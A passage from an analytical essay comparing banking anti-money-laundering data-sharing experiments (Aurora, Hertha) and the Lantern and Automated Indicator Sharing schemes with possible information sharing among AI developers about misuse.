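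Protecting privacy reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers first tried to encrypt all the data in a form that computers could analyse without decrypting it, but the encrypted files were too large, so they encrypted only personal details and added random errors to the payment data. They did not test private set intersection.

Aurora probably overstates how well such a system would work in practice. Its data had no missing entries, every institution used the same format, and the laundering patterns did not change over time. The researchers also chose complex networks well suited to showing the value of combined data. The BIS Innovation Hub considers real-world tests essential and announced a second phase in July 2025 to prepare for them.

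#### A better measure of the added benefit

A later experiment with the Bank of England, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, gives a more modest estimate. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts in one country and 308 million transactions, including 2,000 laundering schemes. The project tested how much a payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks, could add to the banks' own monitoring.

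Banks working alone found 44 per cent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39 per cent. When banks also used the payment system's findings, they found 12 per cent more illicit accounts, which would raise their share from 44 per cent to about 49. The improvement was 26 per cent for laundering patterns that were new to the models.

Every method in Hertha flagged the same share of accounts, so the banks could not improve their results by flagging more people. Hertha's 12 per cent is therefore a fairer measure of what sharing adds than Aurora's threefold increase. But the models flagged 1 per cent of accounts, the same share as were illicit, so at 44 per cent detection more than half of the flagged accounts were innocent.

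Hertha's models also worked far better when they were trained on confirmed past cases. AI providers may have few reliable examples, especially of misuse that spans companies.

### Which scheme is closest to AI misuse

Lantern is the closest match to an agreement among AI developers because its members are private companies, some of them competitors, and an offender can open accounts at several of them under different names. Each company decides under its own rules whether to close an account. Automated Indicator Sharing is a better comparison for the exchange of jailbreaks and technical details of attacks, where the recipient needs to fix a weakness more than to identify a person.

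The banking experiments produced precise figures, but they apply less directly to AI developers. When a payment moves between two banks, both record it, so an investigator can combine their records and follow the money. A prompt sent to Claude leaves no record at OpenAI, so combining the two companies' data would not reveal a network as readily.

Even Lantern has an easier task than AI companies would. Abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and a hash can identify a known image with little doubt. Prompts are often more ambiguous, and AI providers' rules differ. I therefore expect that AI companies would act on less than 73.5 per cent of the ambiguous warnings they received. They might match that rate in clear cases, such as a fraudster who uses the same email address at two companies.

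Lantern has started to cover some misuse of AI. Members shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, up from 327 a year earlier. The most common were links to apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. All the signals came from social media companies, and for 2026 the Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI services.
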